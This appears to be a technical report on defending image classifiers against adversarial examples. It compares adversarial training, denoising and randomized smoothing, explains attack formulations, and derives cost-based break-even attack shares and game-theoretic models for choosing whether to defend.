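# Choosing between adversarial training, denoising and smoothing: how to weigh adversarial accuracy against clean accuracy

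## Two kinds of accuracy and three kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, slightly and on purpose, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, but it is older than that. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the early known instances back to 1988, and in 2004 researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers used in spam filters. By 2013 two groups had independently found an effective way to compute such inputs against neural networks. (Their document is the taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, issues as AI 100-2 E2025.)

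A developer can defend a model by training it on altered inputs, cleaning each input before the model processes it, or taking a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Each defence usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it is difficult to tell when the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### How small is a small change?

In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The change was invisible to the eye, but GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, now labelled the photograph "gibbon", according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

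The nudges were not random. Let J be the cost function that the developers used to train the model, x the picture, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The perturbation was

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each number in the picture, the direction in which a small change increases the model's error. The attack changes every number by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage by considering a model that takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by εmn. This shift can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

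Comparing attacks and defences requires a measure of how much a picture has been changed, and two are in common use. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, each picture is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. That makes 3,072 numbers, which run from 0 to 255 in storage and from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The **ℓ∞ norm** of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker alter all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8 steps out of 255. The **ℓ2 norm** is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of ε = 0.5 in this norm caps the total, which the attacker can spread across many numbers or concentrate in a few. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 or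 a thousand pixels by 8, so at 0.5 each pixel would change by half as much.

The two limits allow different changes to an image. An attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ limit moves the image by √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, in the ℓ2 norm, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who uses the full ℓ2 limit on a single value changes it by about 127 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit permits. A model's adversarial accuracy under one norm therefore doesn't give its exact accuracy under the other, and "robust" means little without a stated norm and ε.

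These limits are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopts 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 because changes that small should not alter an image's true label, and it describes resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient. Real attackers need not keep their changes within any norm limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who used cropping, masking and blurring, rather than gradients, to try to evade a commercial detector of phishing pages.

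### What each accuracy counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack alters the inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on work by Croce and colleagues, lists both for the same network design, WideResNet-28-10, with and without a defence. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model scores 94.78% clean and 0.0% under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. An adversarially trained version, whose training data included 20 million synthetic images, scores 92.16% clean and 67.73% under attack.

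On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the defended model classifies 262 fewer ordinary pictures correctly than the undefended model, but 6,773 more attacked ones. These counts alone don't settle whether to use the defence, because the second comes from a test in which every picture is attacked. The undefended model's score of 0.0% on that test means that it fails whenever a capable attacker tries, but doesn't measure how often anyone will try. If nobody does, the defence adds 262 errors and brings no benefit.

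The attack used for these figures is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both before any attack and under all four attacks, so adversarial accuracy on a given test set cannot exceed clean accuracy.

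Strictly, the quantity of interest is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. The certified accuracy, which counts only pictures with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the correct answer, is a lower bound. Getting the upper bound close to the true value takes some care.

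The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, complains that papers on defences rarely report the undefended baseline, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. For the WideResNet above, the choice of baseline makes a small difference. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points below that of the undefended model on the leaderboard and 3.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel takes as the published figure for the same design.

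### What the attacker knows

The most dangerous attacker knows the model, its parameters and any defence around it, and uses that knowledge to design an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a type of white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

A second attacker has the model but does not know about the defence. If a company puts a denoiser in front of a publicly available classifier, for example, this attacker will compute perturbations against the classifier alone, and the denoiser may well remove them. Whether the attacker knows about the defence matters most for defences outside the classifier. Adversarial training builds the defence into the parameters, so an attacker who has the model already has the defence.

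In the black-box case, a third attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Even so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than a thousand queries.

An attacker can also build or download a substitute model, compute perturbations against it, and only then submit the perturbed inputs to the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, regard this as the most realistic threat, since companies keep parameters secret and can limit queries. They ran nine such attacks across 181 models and found that attackers do better when the substitute matches the target. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended models, defended substitutes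 did better, but by only about 5 points. Just learning whether a model has a defence can therefore help an attacker.

Comparisons between defences should use adversarial accuracy measured against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Many defences have looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them; Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that circumvented thirteen. For predicting losses in a particular application, it may be more realistic to assume a weaker attacker, and the adversarial accuracy will then be higher than the published figure.

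### The three defences

In **adversarial training**, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model at each training step and trains on them with their correct labels. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered pictures equal weight, and the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The extra computation comes during training, and classifying an input afterwards takes no more computation than before. However, any loss of clean accuracy is in the parameters, so it applies to every later input, attacked or not. Adversarial training also gives no proof of robustness, so a model that withstands one attack may still fail against another.

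**Denoising**, which many papers call purification, changes the input. A separate model tries to remove the perturbation and passes the cleaned image to a classifier that can stay unchanged. The denoiser has to be trained, and running it on every input adds computation each time the classifier is used. It may also remove detail that the classifier needs. Denoising alone doesn't provide a proof of robustness.

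**Randomized smoothing** makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise, σ, protects against larger perturbations but lowers clean accuracy. Developers usually train the underlying classifier on noisy images so that it can handle them, but the method adds more computation at prediction time, because each prediction requires many runs of the classifier instead of one. Cohen and colleagues prove that if one answer wins the vote by a sufficient margin, no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change it. Because the system estimates the vote from a finite sample, this guarantee holds with a probability that the user can set as close to 1 as desired, but not to exactly 1.

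In this report, "smoothing" on its own means randomized smoothing. The word causes confusion because it has at least two other uses. One is input filtering, such as a fixed blur, a median filter or JPEG compression, which smooths the picture once, with no vote and no guarantee. This is closer to denoising than to randomized smoothing, although a filter applies the same operation to every picture and is not trained on pictures. Another is label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfidence by changing the target labels and leaves the pictures unchanged. In ordinary training the target for a panda is 100% "panda" and 0% everything else; label smoothing might change this to 90% "panda", with the remaining 10% shared among the other labels.

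### Two numbers and no exchange rate

Vassilev and colleagues identify three classes of mitigation that have held up against evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. These are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a network's behaviour directly but still requires too much computation for large models. Denoising is not listed on its own. It appears only as part of randomized smoothing, in a scheme that places a pretrained denoiser before a standard classifier. This omission is weak evidence, but many defences have failed under adaptive attack, so anyone considering a denoiser has reason to ask who has tried to break it.

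They also describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent to all three, which may be slightly too strong. In the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder tasks, clean accuracy does fall. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or a closely related design, and found that they lost 3.5 to 17.5 points of clean accuracy on average, depending on the dataset and the norm. Only two had higher clean accuracy than their undefended counterparts, both by less than half a point.

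Vassilev and colleagues recommend using the Pareto front to think about such trade-offs. A model is on the front if no other model is better on either clean or adversarial accuracy and no worse on the other. A few RobustBench entries, all for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, show how much this helps in choosing a model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
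| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Top entry, a much larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ensemble of several networks | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The 2018 model can be ruled out, since each of the three defended models below it is better on both counts. Neither the top entry nor the ensemble is better on both, because the top entry is about 5.7 points more accurate under attack and the ensemble is about 1.6 points more accurate on clean inputs. The ensemble seems to make the undefended model pointless only because of which models are being compared. Anyone who has the compute to run several large networks can also run a better undefended one, and the best that Bunzel lists reaches 99.50% on clean inputs.

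Another limit of the leaderboard is that Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that use randomness or run an optimization for each input, because standard attacks on these are unreliable. That rules out randomized smoothing and many denoisers, so no single table ranks all three defences. Comparing defences also takes at least two numbers, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy, and the latter is different for each norm and each ε. A defence that is excellent against small perturbations may be mediocre against large ones.

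*Robust Alignment* (2026) scores defences by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which gives the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 about 80% and the undefended one about 47%. This mean is the right summary only if half of an application's inputs are adversarial and errors on clean and adversarial inputs are equally harmful. When there are no attacks, the undefended model is more accurate, at 94.78% against 92.16%. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies, arguing that any single score hides information.

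That is sound advice for a benchmark, which has no particular user. Someone who has to deploy one model must combine the numbers, and the weights can only come from the application: how often attacks occur, how large they are, and how much harm each kind of error does. Given those, a defence does more good than harm once the share of inputs that are attacks passes a certain threshold. Vassilev and colleagues leave each organization to set its own priorities and deliberately don't address how it should decide.

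## How often must attacks occur before a defence pays?

The threshold comes from putting a price on each kind of error. Let p be the attack share, the fraction of all inputs in use that are adversarial. Let an error on a clean input cost c_n and an error on an attacked input cost c_a, in money, staff time or any other common unit. A model with clean accuracy a and adversarial accuracy r then has an expected cost per input of

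C = c_n(1 − p)(1 − a) + c_a · p(1 − r).

The first term is the fraction of inputs that are clean, 1 − p, times the fraction of those that the model misclassifies, 1 − a. The second term is the same product for attacked inputs.

Now compare an undefended model with a defended one. Write Δa for the clean accuracy that the defence loses and Δr for the adversarial accuracy that it gains. Per input, the defence adds c_n(1 − p)Δa to the cost of ordinary errors and takes c_a · pΔr off the cost of attacks. It pays when the saving is larger than the addition, which rearranges to

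p/(1 − p) > (c_n/c_a) · (Δa/Δr).

The left side is the number of attacked inputs per clean input. Suppose that a defence loses 1 point of clean accuracy and gains 50 points of adversarial accuracy, and that all errors cost the same. It pays once there is more than one attacked input for every 50 clean ones. Writing k for the cost ratio c_a/c_n and solving for p gives the break-even attack share:

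p* = Δa / (Δa + kΔr).

Because r is a single number, the formula assumes one kind of attack at one perturbation size. If sizes vary, r has to be an average over them. The formula also assumes that attackers alter the same sorts of input that ordinary users supply. If attackers only disguise malware as harmless files, r should be the accuracy on disguised malware, which may be quite different from the accuracy on a whole test set.

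### A worked example on CIFAR-10

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, work with the case in which both errors cost the same. Their correct classification rate is the share of all inputs, clean and attacked together, that a model gets right:

(1 − p)a + p · r.

When k = 1, the model with the highest rate also has the lowest cost. They applied this to the influential early adversarially trained networks from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), and reported that the undefended network does better when fewer than about 17% of inputs are adversarial.

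Mądry and colleagues' own table gives a slightly lower figure. Their larger network scores 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. They attacked both versions within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using the single gradient step introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

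| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Break-even attack share (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 32.7% | 56.1% | 25.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% | 15.7% |

Under the strongest of these attacks, the defence gains 42.3 points and p* is 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or 15.7%. No attack in the table gives 17%, so Samsinger and colleagues may have read that figure off the crossing in their graph. The difference is too small to change their argument.

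If 1,000 of 10,000 pictures are adversarial, the undefended network classifies about 8,603 correctly and the defended one 8,315. If 2,000 are adversarial, the undefended network gets 7,686 right and the defended one 7,900, so the defended network becomes more accurate somewhere between those two attack rates.

The break-even share also depends on how strong the attack is. Against the single-step attack, the undefended network still classifies a third of the pictures correctly, so the defence can recover fewer pictures and attacks must be more frequent to justify it. Going from 7 to 20 steps also raises the break-even share, because the extra steps lower the defended network's accuracy by 4.2 points but lower the undefended network's accuracy, which was already near zero, by only 0.6.

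Treating all errors as equally harmful is often unrealistic. The next table repeats the calculation, giving errors on attacked inputs 10 and 50 times the weight of ordinary errors. It also adds the more recent WideResNet-28-10 pair from RobustBench, where the defence lowers clean accuracy by 2.62 points and raises accuracy under attack by 67.73 points.

| Pair of models | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
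|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 15.7% | 1.8% | 0.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 3.7% | 0.39% | 0.08% |

The newer defence breaks even with about a quarter as many attacks. Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 10 has a bigger effect, cutting the break-even share by a factor of more than eight in both rows. Estimating the costs therefore deserves at least as much effort as finding a slightly better model.

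When the attack share is easier to guess than the harm errors do, you can solve the formula for the ratio of harms instead. At an attack share of 1%, Mądry and colleagues' defence is worth using if an error on an attacked input does more than 18.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one. For the WideResNet, the threshold is 3.8 times.

### Choosing among more than two models

A model's correct classification rate, plotted against the attack share p, is a straight line from its clean accuracy at p = 0 to its adversarial accuracy at p = 1. The best model for a given p is the one whose line is highest there.

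The best undefended CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list has 99.50% clean accuracy, and we assume it gets nothing right under attack. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, this model is a better choice than the ensemble or the top entry from the earlier RobustBench table when up to 5.9% of inputs are attacked. The ensemble is best from 5.9% to 21.5%, and the top entry is best above that. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as a clean error, the two thresholds fall to 0.6% and 2.7%.

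Some models are not the best choice at any attack share. Samsinger and colleagues drew these lines for four settings of a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. The undefended model was best below an attack share of about 10%, one setting was best between 10% and 30%, and another was best above 30%. The other two settings were never best. This test is stricter than the Pareto front, because a model that no other single model beats on both accuracies can still lie below one model's line at low attack shares and below another's at high ones.

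### A quick screen, and the cost of training

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reach a simpler rule by making two assumptions. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and z the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its adversarial accuracy is zero. They also assume that attacks achieve nothing against the robust model, which therefore scores A − z on attacked and clean inputs alike. Then Δa = z and Δr = A − z, and with equal costs the break-even share is z/A. In other words, the defence pays if

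z < A · p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defence is worth using only if the robust model is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 points.

Both assumptions favour the defence. A real defence can gain at most A − z, so its break-even share is at least z/A when all errors count equally. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the simple rule gives 8.3%, about half of the 15.7% calculated from the measured accuracies, because attacks hurt the robust model badly. For the WideResNet, the rule gives 2.8% and the measured accuracies give 3.7%. A developer can therefore reject any defence that fails the rule without running any attacks, but a defence that passes still needs the full calculation.

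Raff and colleagues also give a version for unequal costs, but the printed equation is missing a factor of z, both in the 2023 preprint and in Raff and colleagues' published version of 2025. Starting again from their assumptions, the largest affordable loss is

z = kpA / (1 + (k − 1)p).

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, this is 8.7 points at a cost ratio of 10 and 31.9 points at a cost ratio of 50. They themselves consider equal costs unrealistic. When a lender's model approves the wrong loan by accident, the borrower may return the money or a court may recover it. When a fraudster causes the error, they will have moved the money out of reach, and the loss could be orders of magnitude larger.

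Their last refinement is the cost of training the robust model. Let D be the extra training cost per prediction and c the common cost of an error. The two models break even when

c(1 − p)(1 − A) + cp = D + c(1 − A + z).

The left side simplifies to c(1 − A + Ap), which leaves c(Ap − z) = D. The printed equation subtracts the term for the robust model's attacked inputs when it should add it, but the result printed below it, c = D/(Ap − z), is correct. D is a cost per prediction, so whether the defence pays depends heavily on the number of predictions. Suppose that robust training costs an extra $100,000, each error costs $1, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and the defence lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The defence then saves an average of $0.0045 per prediction, and the developer recovers the $100,000 after about 22 million predictions. If z is larger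 than Ap, the developer never recovers the money, however many predictions the model makes.

Raff and colleagues put the computation for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. That looks high for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues took seven attack steps for each training picture, which implies roughly eight times the computation for the same network. A defence can also cost more to run, as randomized smoothing does. With measured accuracies, a total training premium T, N predictions and an extra running cost e per prediction, the general condition is

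c_a · pΔr − c_n(1 − p)Δa > T/N + e.

Raff and colleagues use their model to recommend against robust training for most companies. The algebra alone can't support that, since the answer depends on p and k, and their case rests mainly on a judgement that attacks on most business systems are rare. In support, they also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but this contradicts the formula, in which the saving c(Ap − z) rises with A. An attack does no extra damage on an input that the model would have got wrong anyway.

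### When the attacker chooses

The analysis so far treats p as fixed, as does some game-theoretic work. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the probability of facing an attacker is a fixed parameter, and the attacker decides only how to attack. Samsinger and colleagues let the attacker decide whether to attack.

Their game has two players who move at the same time. The defender picks the undefended or the defended model, and the attacker either attacks or refrains. The attacker can reach only a limited share of the inputs; call it p_max. Each attempt costs the attacker o, a success brings a gain g, and a failure brings a penalty f. If attacks succeed with probability s, an attempt has an expected profit of sg − (1 − s)f − o. This is positive when s exceeds

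μ = (o + f)/(g + f),

which is the attacker's own break-even success rate.

On Mądry and colleagues' figures, attacks leave the undefended network wrong on 96.5% of pictures and the defended one wrong on 54.2%. The attacker's best response depends on where μ falls. If μ is below 54.2%, attacking pays against either model. If it is above 96.5%, attacking never pays. In between, it pays only against the undefended model. The defender's best response is the rule from before: use the undefended model if the expected attack share is below p*, and the defended one if it is above. (Samsinger and colleagues adjust p* for any difference in running costs, which is close to zero for adversarial training.)

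In the middle range, if p_max is larger than p*, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the defender defends, the attacker stops. Once attacks stop, the defender does better to switch to the more accurate undefended model, which makes attacking profitable again. The only equilibrium has both players choosing at random. The defender uses the undefended model with probability

(r_d − 1 + μ)/Δr,

where r_d is the defended model's adversarial accuracy, and the attacker attacks just often enough to bring the attack share to p*. With μ = 70%, the defender would leave the model undefended 37% of the time. An attacker who could reach 45% of the inputs would attack 35% of the time, which makes 15.7% of all inputs adversarial. Oddly, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's numbers: the attacker's payoffs set the defender's probabilities, and the defender's accuracies set the attack share.

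Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this equilibrium matters much in practice, because a small deviation by either player gives the other a reason to abandon the mixture. They also think that μ is usually close to zero, because perturbations take little computation and attackers seldom face a penalty for failing. A follow-up by Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, supports this view. They measured accuracy and computation for three network designs and four attacks, and found that even attacks requiring very little computation can be worthwhile for an attacker. These include single perturbations that work on many images and transfer attacks with only a few optimization steps.

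If μ is near zero, a rational attacker attacks every input within reach, and the attack share equals p_max. Samsinger and colleagues therefore call p_max the most important quantity in the game. Their final rule is not to defend when p_max is at or below Δa/(Δa + Δr). The rule works even if the defender knows nothing about the attacker's motives, because no strategy can push the attack share above p_max. They suggest that p_max might realistically be as low as 1%, in which case a defender could sensibly leave the model undefended, even knowing that somebody will always attack it.

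That conclusion depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The rule assumes equal costs, but at a cost ratio of 50 the break-even share for the same network is 0.37%, so a p_max of 1% would justify the defence. The game also assumes a fixed total number of inputs, but if anyone can submit as many as they like, an attacker can raise the attack share by sending more.

### Does an undefended model invite attacks?

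Attackers may notice that a model is undefended and attack it more often. The attack share p would then be higher for the undefended model than for the defended one, and a calculation that uses the same p for both would make the undefended model look better than it is.

Samsinger and colleagues' best responses show when the objection holds. If attacks are cheap enough to be profitable against both models, the attacker attacks at full strength either way, so the defence has no deterrent effect. If attacks are never profitable, there is nothing to deter. Deterrence works only between these cases, when the attacker would attack the undefended model but not the defended one.

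Suppose that μ falls in that range and that the attacker sees which model is in place before deciding. The defended network then faces no attacks and scores 87.3%. The undefended one faces attacks on every input within the attacker's reach and scores 95.2% minus 0.917 points for each percentage point of attacks. Defending is better once p_max exceeds 7.9/91.7, or 8.6%, compared with 15.7% without deterrence. With perfect deterrence, the threshold also falls from 1.8% to 0.8% at a cost ratio of 10, and from 0.37% to 0.16% at 50. Deterrence can therefore roughly halve the break-even share, which matters in a close case but doesn't justify defending against a negligible threat.

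A defence may also deter only some attackers, because attacks have set-up costs, such as studying the target or training a substitute model. In the game, attackers pay these costs whether or not they go on to attack, so the costs never affect the decision. Real attackers can avoid them by choosing another target. For an attacker who can reach 1,000 inputs, gains $1 from each success and pays almost nothing per attempt, the undefended network is worth about $965 and the defended one about $542. With set-up costs of $700, this attacker would attack only the undefended network. If leaving the model undefended doubled the number of attacks in this way, defending would be worthwhile once the undefended model faced an attack share of about 11%.

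Samsinger and colleagues work from assumed payoffs, not observed behaviour, so their analysis doesn't show how many attackers have costs in that range. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) objects more broadly that defenders in such games don't have access to the attacker's valuations. The same difficulty arises in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022), where the defender of a wireless signal classifier chooses a level of defence, not just whether to defend. The equilibrium level leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and refraining, so finding it requires knowing what an attack costs the attacker. A defender without that knowledge can run the cost formula twice, with a separate guess at the attack share for each model, and see whether the answer changes.

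### What the attacker believes

Attackers who can't see the model have to guess whether it has a defence, and their guess also affects the break-even share. Fenaux and colleagues tested this with attacks computed on a substitute model. Their 12 undefended CIFAR-10 targets misclassify 5.98% of clean pictures on average, and their 66 defended ones 12.28%. When the attacker guesses correctly and uses a substitute that is likewise defended or undefended, average error over their nine attacks is 77.41% for undefended targets and 21.28% for defended ones. If errors on clean and attacked pictures count equally, the break-even share is 10.1%. This figure is rough because the two groups contain different network designs.

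If the attacker wrongly expects a defence and uses a defended substitute, average error on the undefended targets is 26.83%, and the break-even share rises to 53%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the undefended targets do slightly better than the defended ones even under this attack, with 32.38% error against 32.56%, so the defence would not reduce overall error at any share of attacks from such an attacker.

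A defender can exploit this by being unpredictable. Fenaux and colleagues solved a game in which every input is adversarial and the attacker picks both the attack and the kind of substitute. On ImageNet, the defender's best strategy is to use an undefended model 11.73% of the time. Announcing a fixed choice instead lowers accuracy by 0.18 points. On CIFAR-10, the best strategy is to always defend.

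That CIFAR-10 result depends on every input being attacked, whereas an undefended model has its advantage on clean inputs. By Fenaux and colleagues' figures, a defender who sent a random 14% of all inputs to an undefended model would cut average clean error by about 0.9 points. The attacker's best option would still be the attack aimed at defended models, and average error on attacked inputs would rise by only about 0.05 points. An attacker who computed each perturbation against both kinds of substitute at once might do better, but they did not test this.

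## Adversarial training: high adversarial accuracy at a lasting cost on clean inputs

A developer who uses adversarial training fixes both sides of the break-even calculation, the clean accuracy lost and the adversarial accuracy gained, before the model goes into use. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard mathematical form:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

As before, J is the cost function, θ the model's parameters, x a picture and y its correct label. The inner maximization searches for the permitted perturbation δ that maximizes the model's error on x. The outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the average (E in the formula) of this worst-case error over the training pictures.

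### The training loop

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each picture in a training batch, PGD starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the update

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Each step is the gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with a smaller step size, α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted picture, which under an ℓ∞ limit means clipping each value to its allowed range. If a value is originally 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε = 8, anything from 92 to 108 is allowed. From a random start at 103, upward steps of 2 give 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, almost enough to cross the permitted range.

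The outer update is an ordinary training step, except that it uses the perturbed picture x′ with the correct label:

θ ← θ − τ ∇_θ J(θ, x′, y),

where τ is the learning rate. The next batch then faces an attack on the updated model. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this shortcut: under certain conditions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the right gradient for reducing the worst-case error. Neural networks break some of those conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case cost fell steadily in training anyway.

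Adversarial training also depends on PGD finding perturbations that are close to the worst ones. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images ended with tightly grouped losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, though it can't rule out a rare perturbation that gradients don't lead to.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adding seven of them multiplies the computation for training by about eight. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than ten times. Prediction takes no more computation than before, because the finished network classifies inputs without running PGD.

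Taking one large step instead of seven small ones reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues tried this at large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces but had no resistance to PGD. Later researchers have made single-step training more stable, and Zhang and colleagues cite two methods that remove most of the extra computation.

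### Why clean accuracy falls

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the loss of clean accuracy with an artificial task simple enough to solve by hand. Each input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean just above 0 for class +1 or just below 0 for class −1.

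Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. A guess based on one of them is right about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a guess based on it is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training learns to rely on this average because it is much more accurate than the strong feature.

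An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, since 0.06 can't turn a +1 into a −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

A classifier can't use the weak features only when they are genuine, because it can't distinguish genuine ones from those an attacker has altered. On clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong about 5% of the time and conflicts with the weak features, so the classifier gains accuracy by following the weak features in those cases. An attacker can create an identical conflict on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. For each extra clean input the classifier gets right by following the weak features, it therefore gets 19 more wrong under attack. Tsipras and colleagues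 prove that no classifier can avoid this 19-to-1 tradeoff. At 96% clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy is at most 76%, and at 99% it is at most 19%.

If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, the defence in this task breaks even when 5% of inputs are attacked, since it loses about 5 points of clean accuracy and gains about 95 points of adversarial accuracy. Because the ratio of loss to gain is constant, it is best to rely fully on the weak features when the attacked share is below 5% and to ignore them completely when it is above 5%.

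Adversarial training makes a linear classifier discard weak features. An attacker can reduce the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each weight carries a penalty proportional to ε. If a feature's average agreement with the label is smaller than ε, it does more harm than good, and training reduces its weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels with very little connection to the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose connection was above a certain threshold. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised adversarial accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%.

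### Is the loss inevitable?

The theorem applies to a task in which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, because the only reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time. This problem doesn't arise in tasks where every example of one class is more than 2ε away from every example of the others, because no perturbed picture can then be within ε of two classes. In those tasks, a rule that assigns each picture to the class within ε of it is right on every input, attacked or not.

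A boundary that separates the classes perfectly on clean inputs can still fail under attack if the classes are too close together. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between segments of length ε. A classifier can label every clean input correctly, but every input is within ε of a segment with the other label, so an attacker always succeeds against that classifier.

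Even when the classes are far enough apart, the network has to learn a boundary that avoids the whole permitted region around each picture. Mądry and colleagues point out that this boundary can be far more complicated than one that only separates the pictures themselves. In their experiments, small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every picture to the same class when trained with PGD. Some of the loss in clean accuracy may therefore come from networks that are too small.

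Another possible cause is a shortage of data. Tsipras and colleagues describe a result by Schmidt and colleagues for a task in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. Learning a robust classifier for this task takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, but with unlimited data a single classifier can be both. *Robust Alignment* extends this Gaussian model and proves that unlabelled examples can close this gap, and that a number growing only with the square root of the input's dimension is enough.

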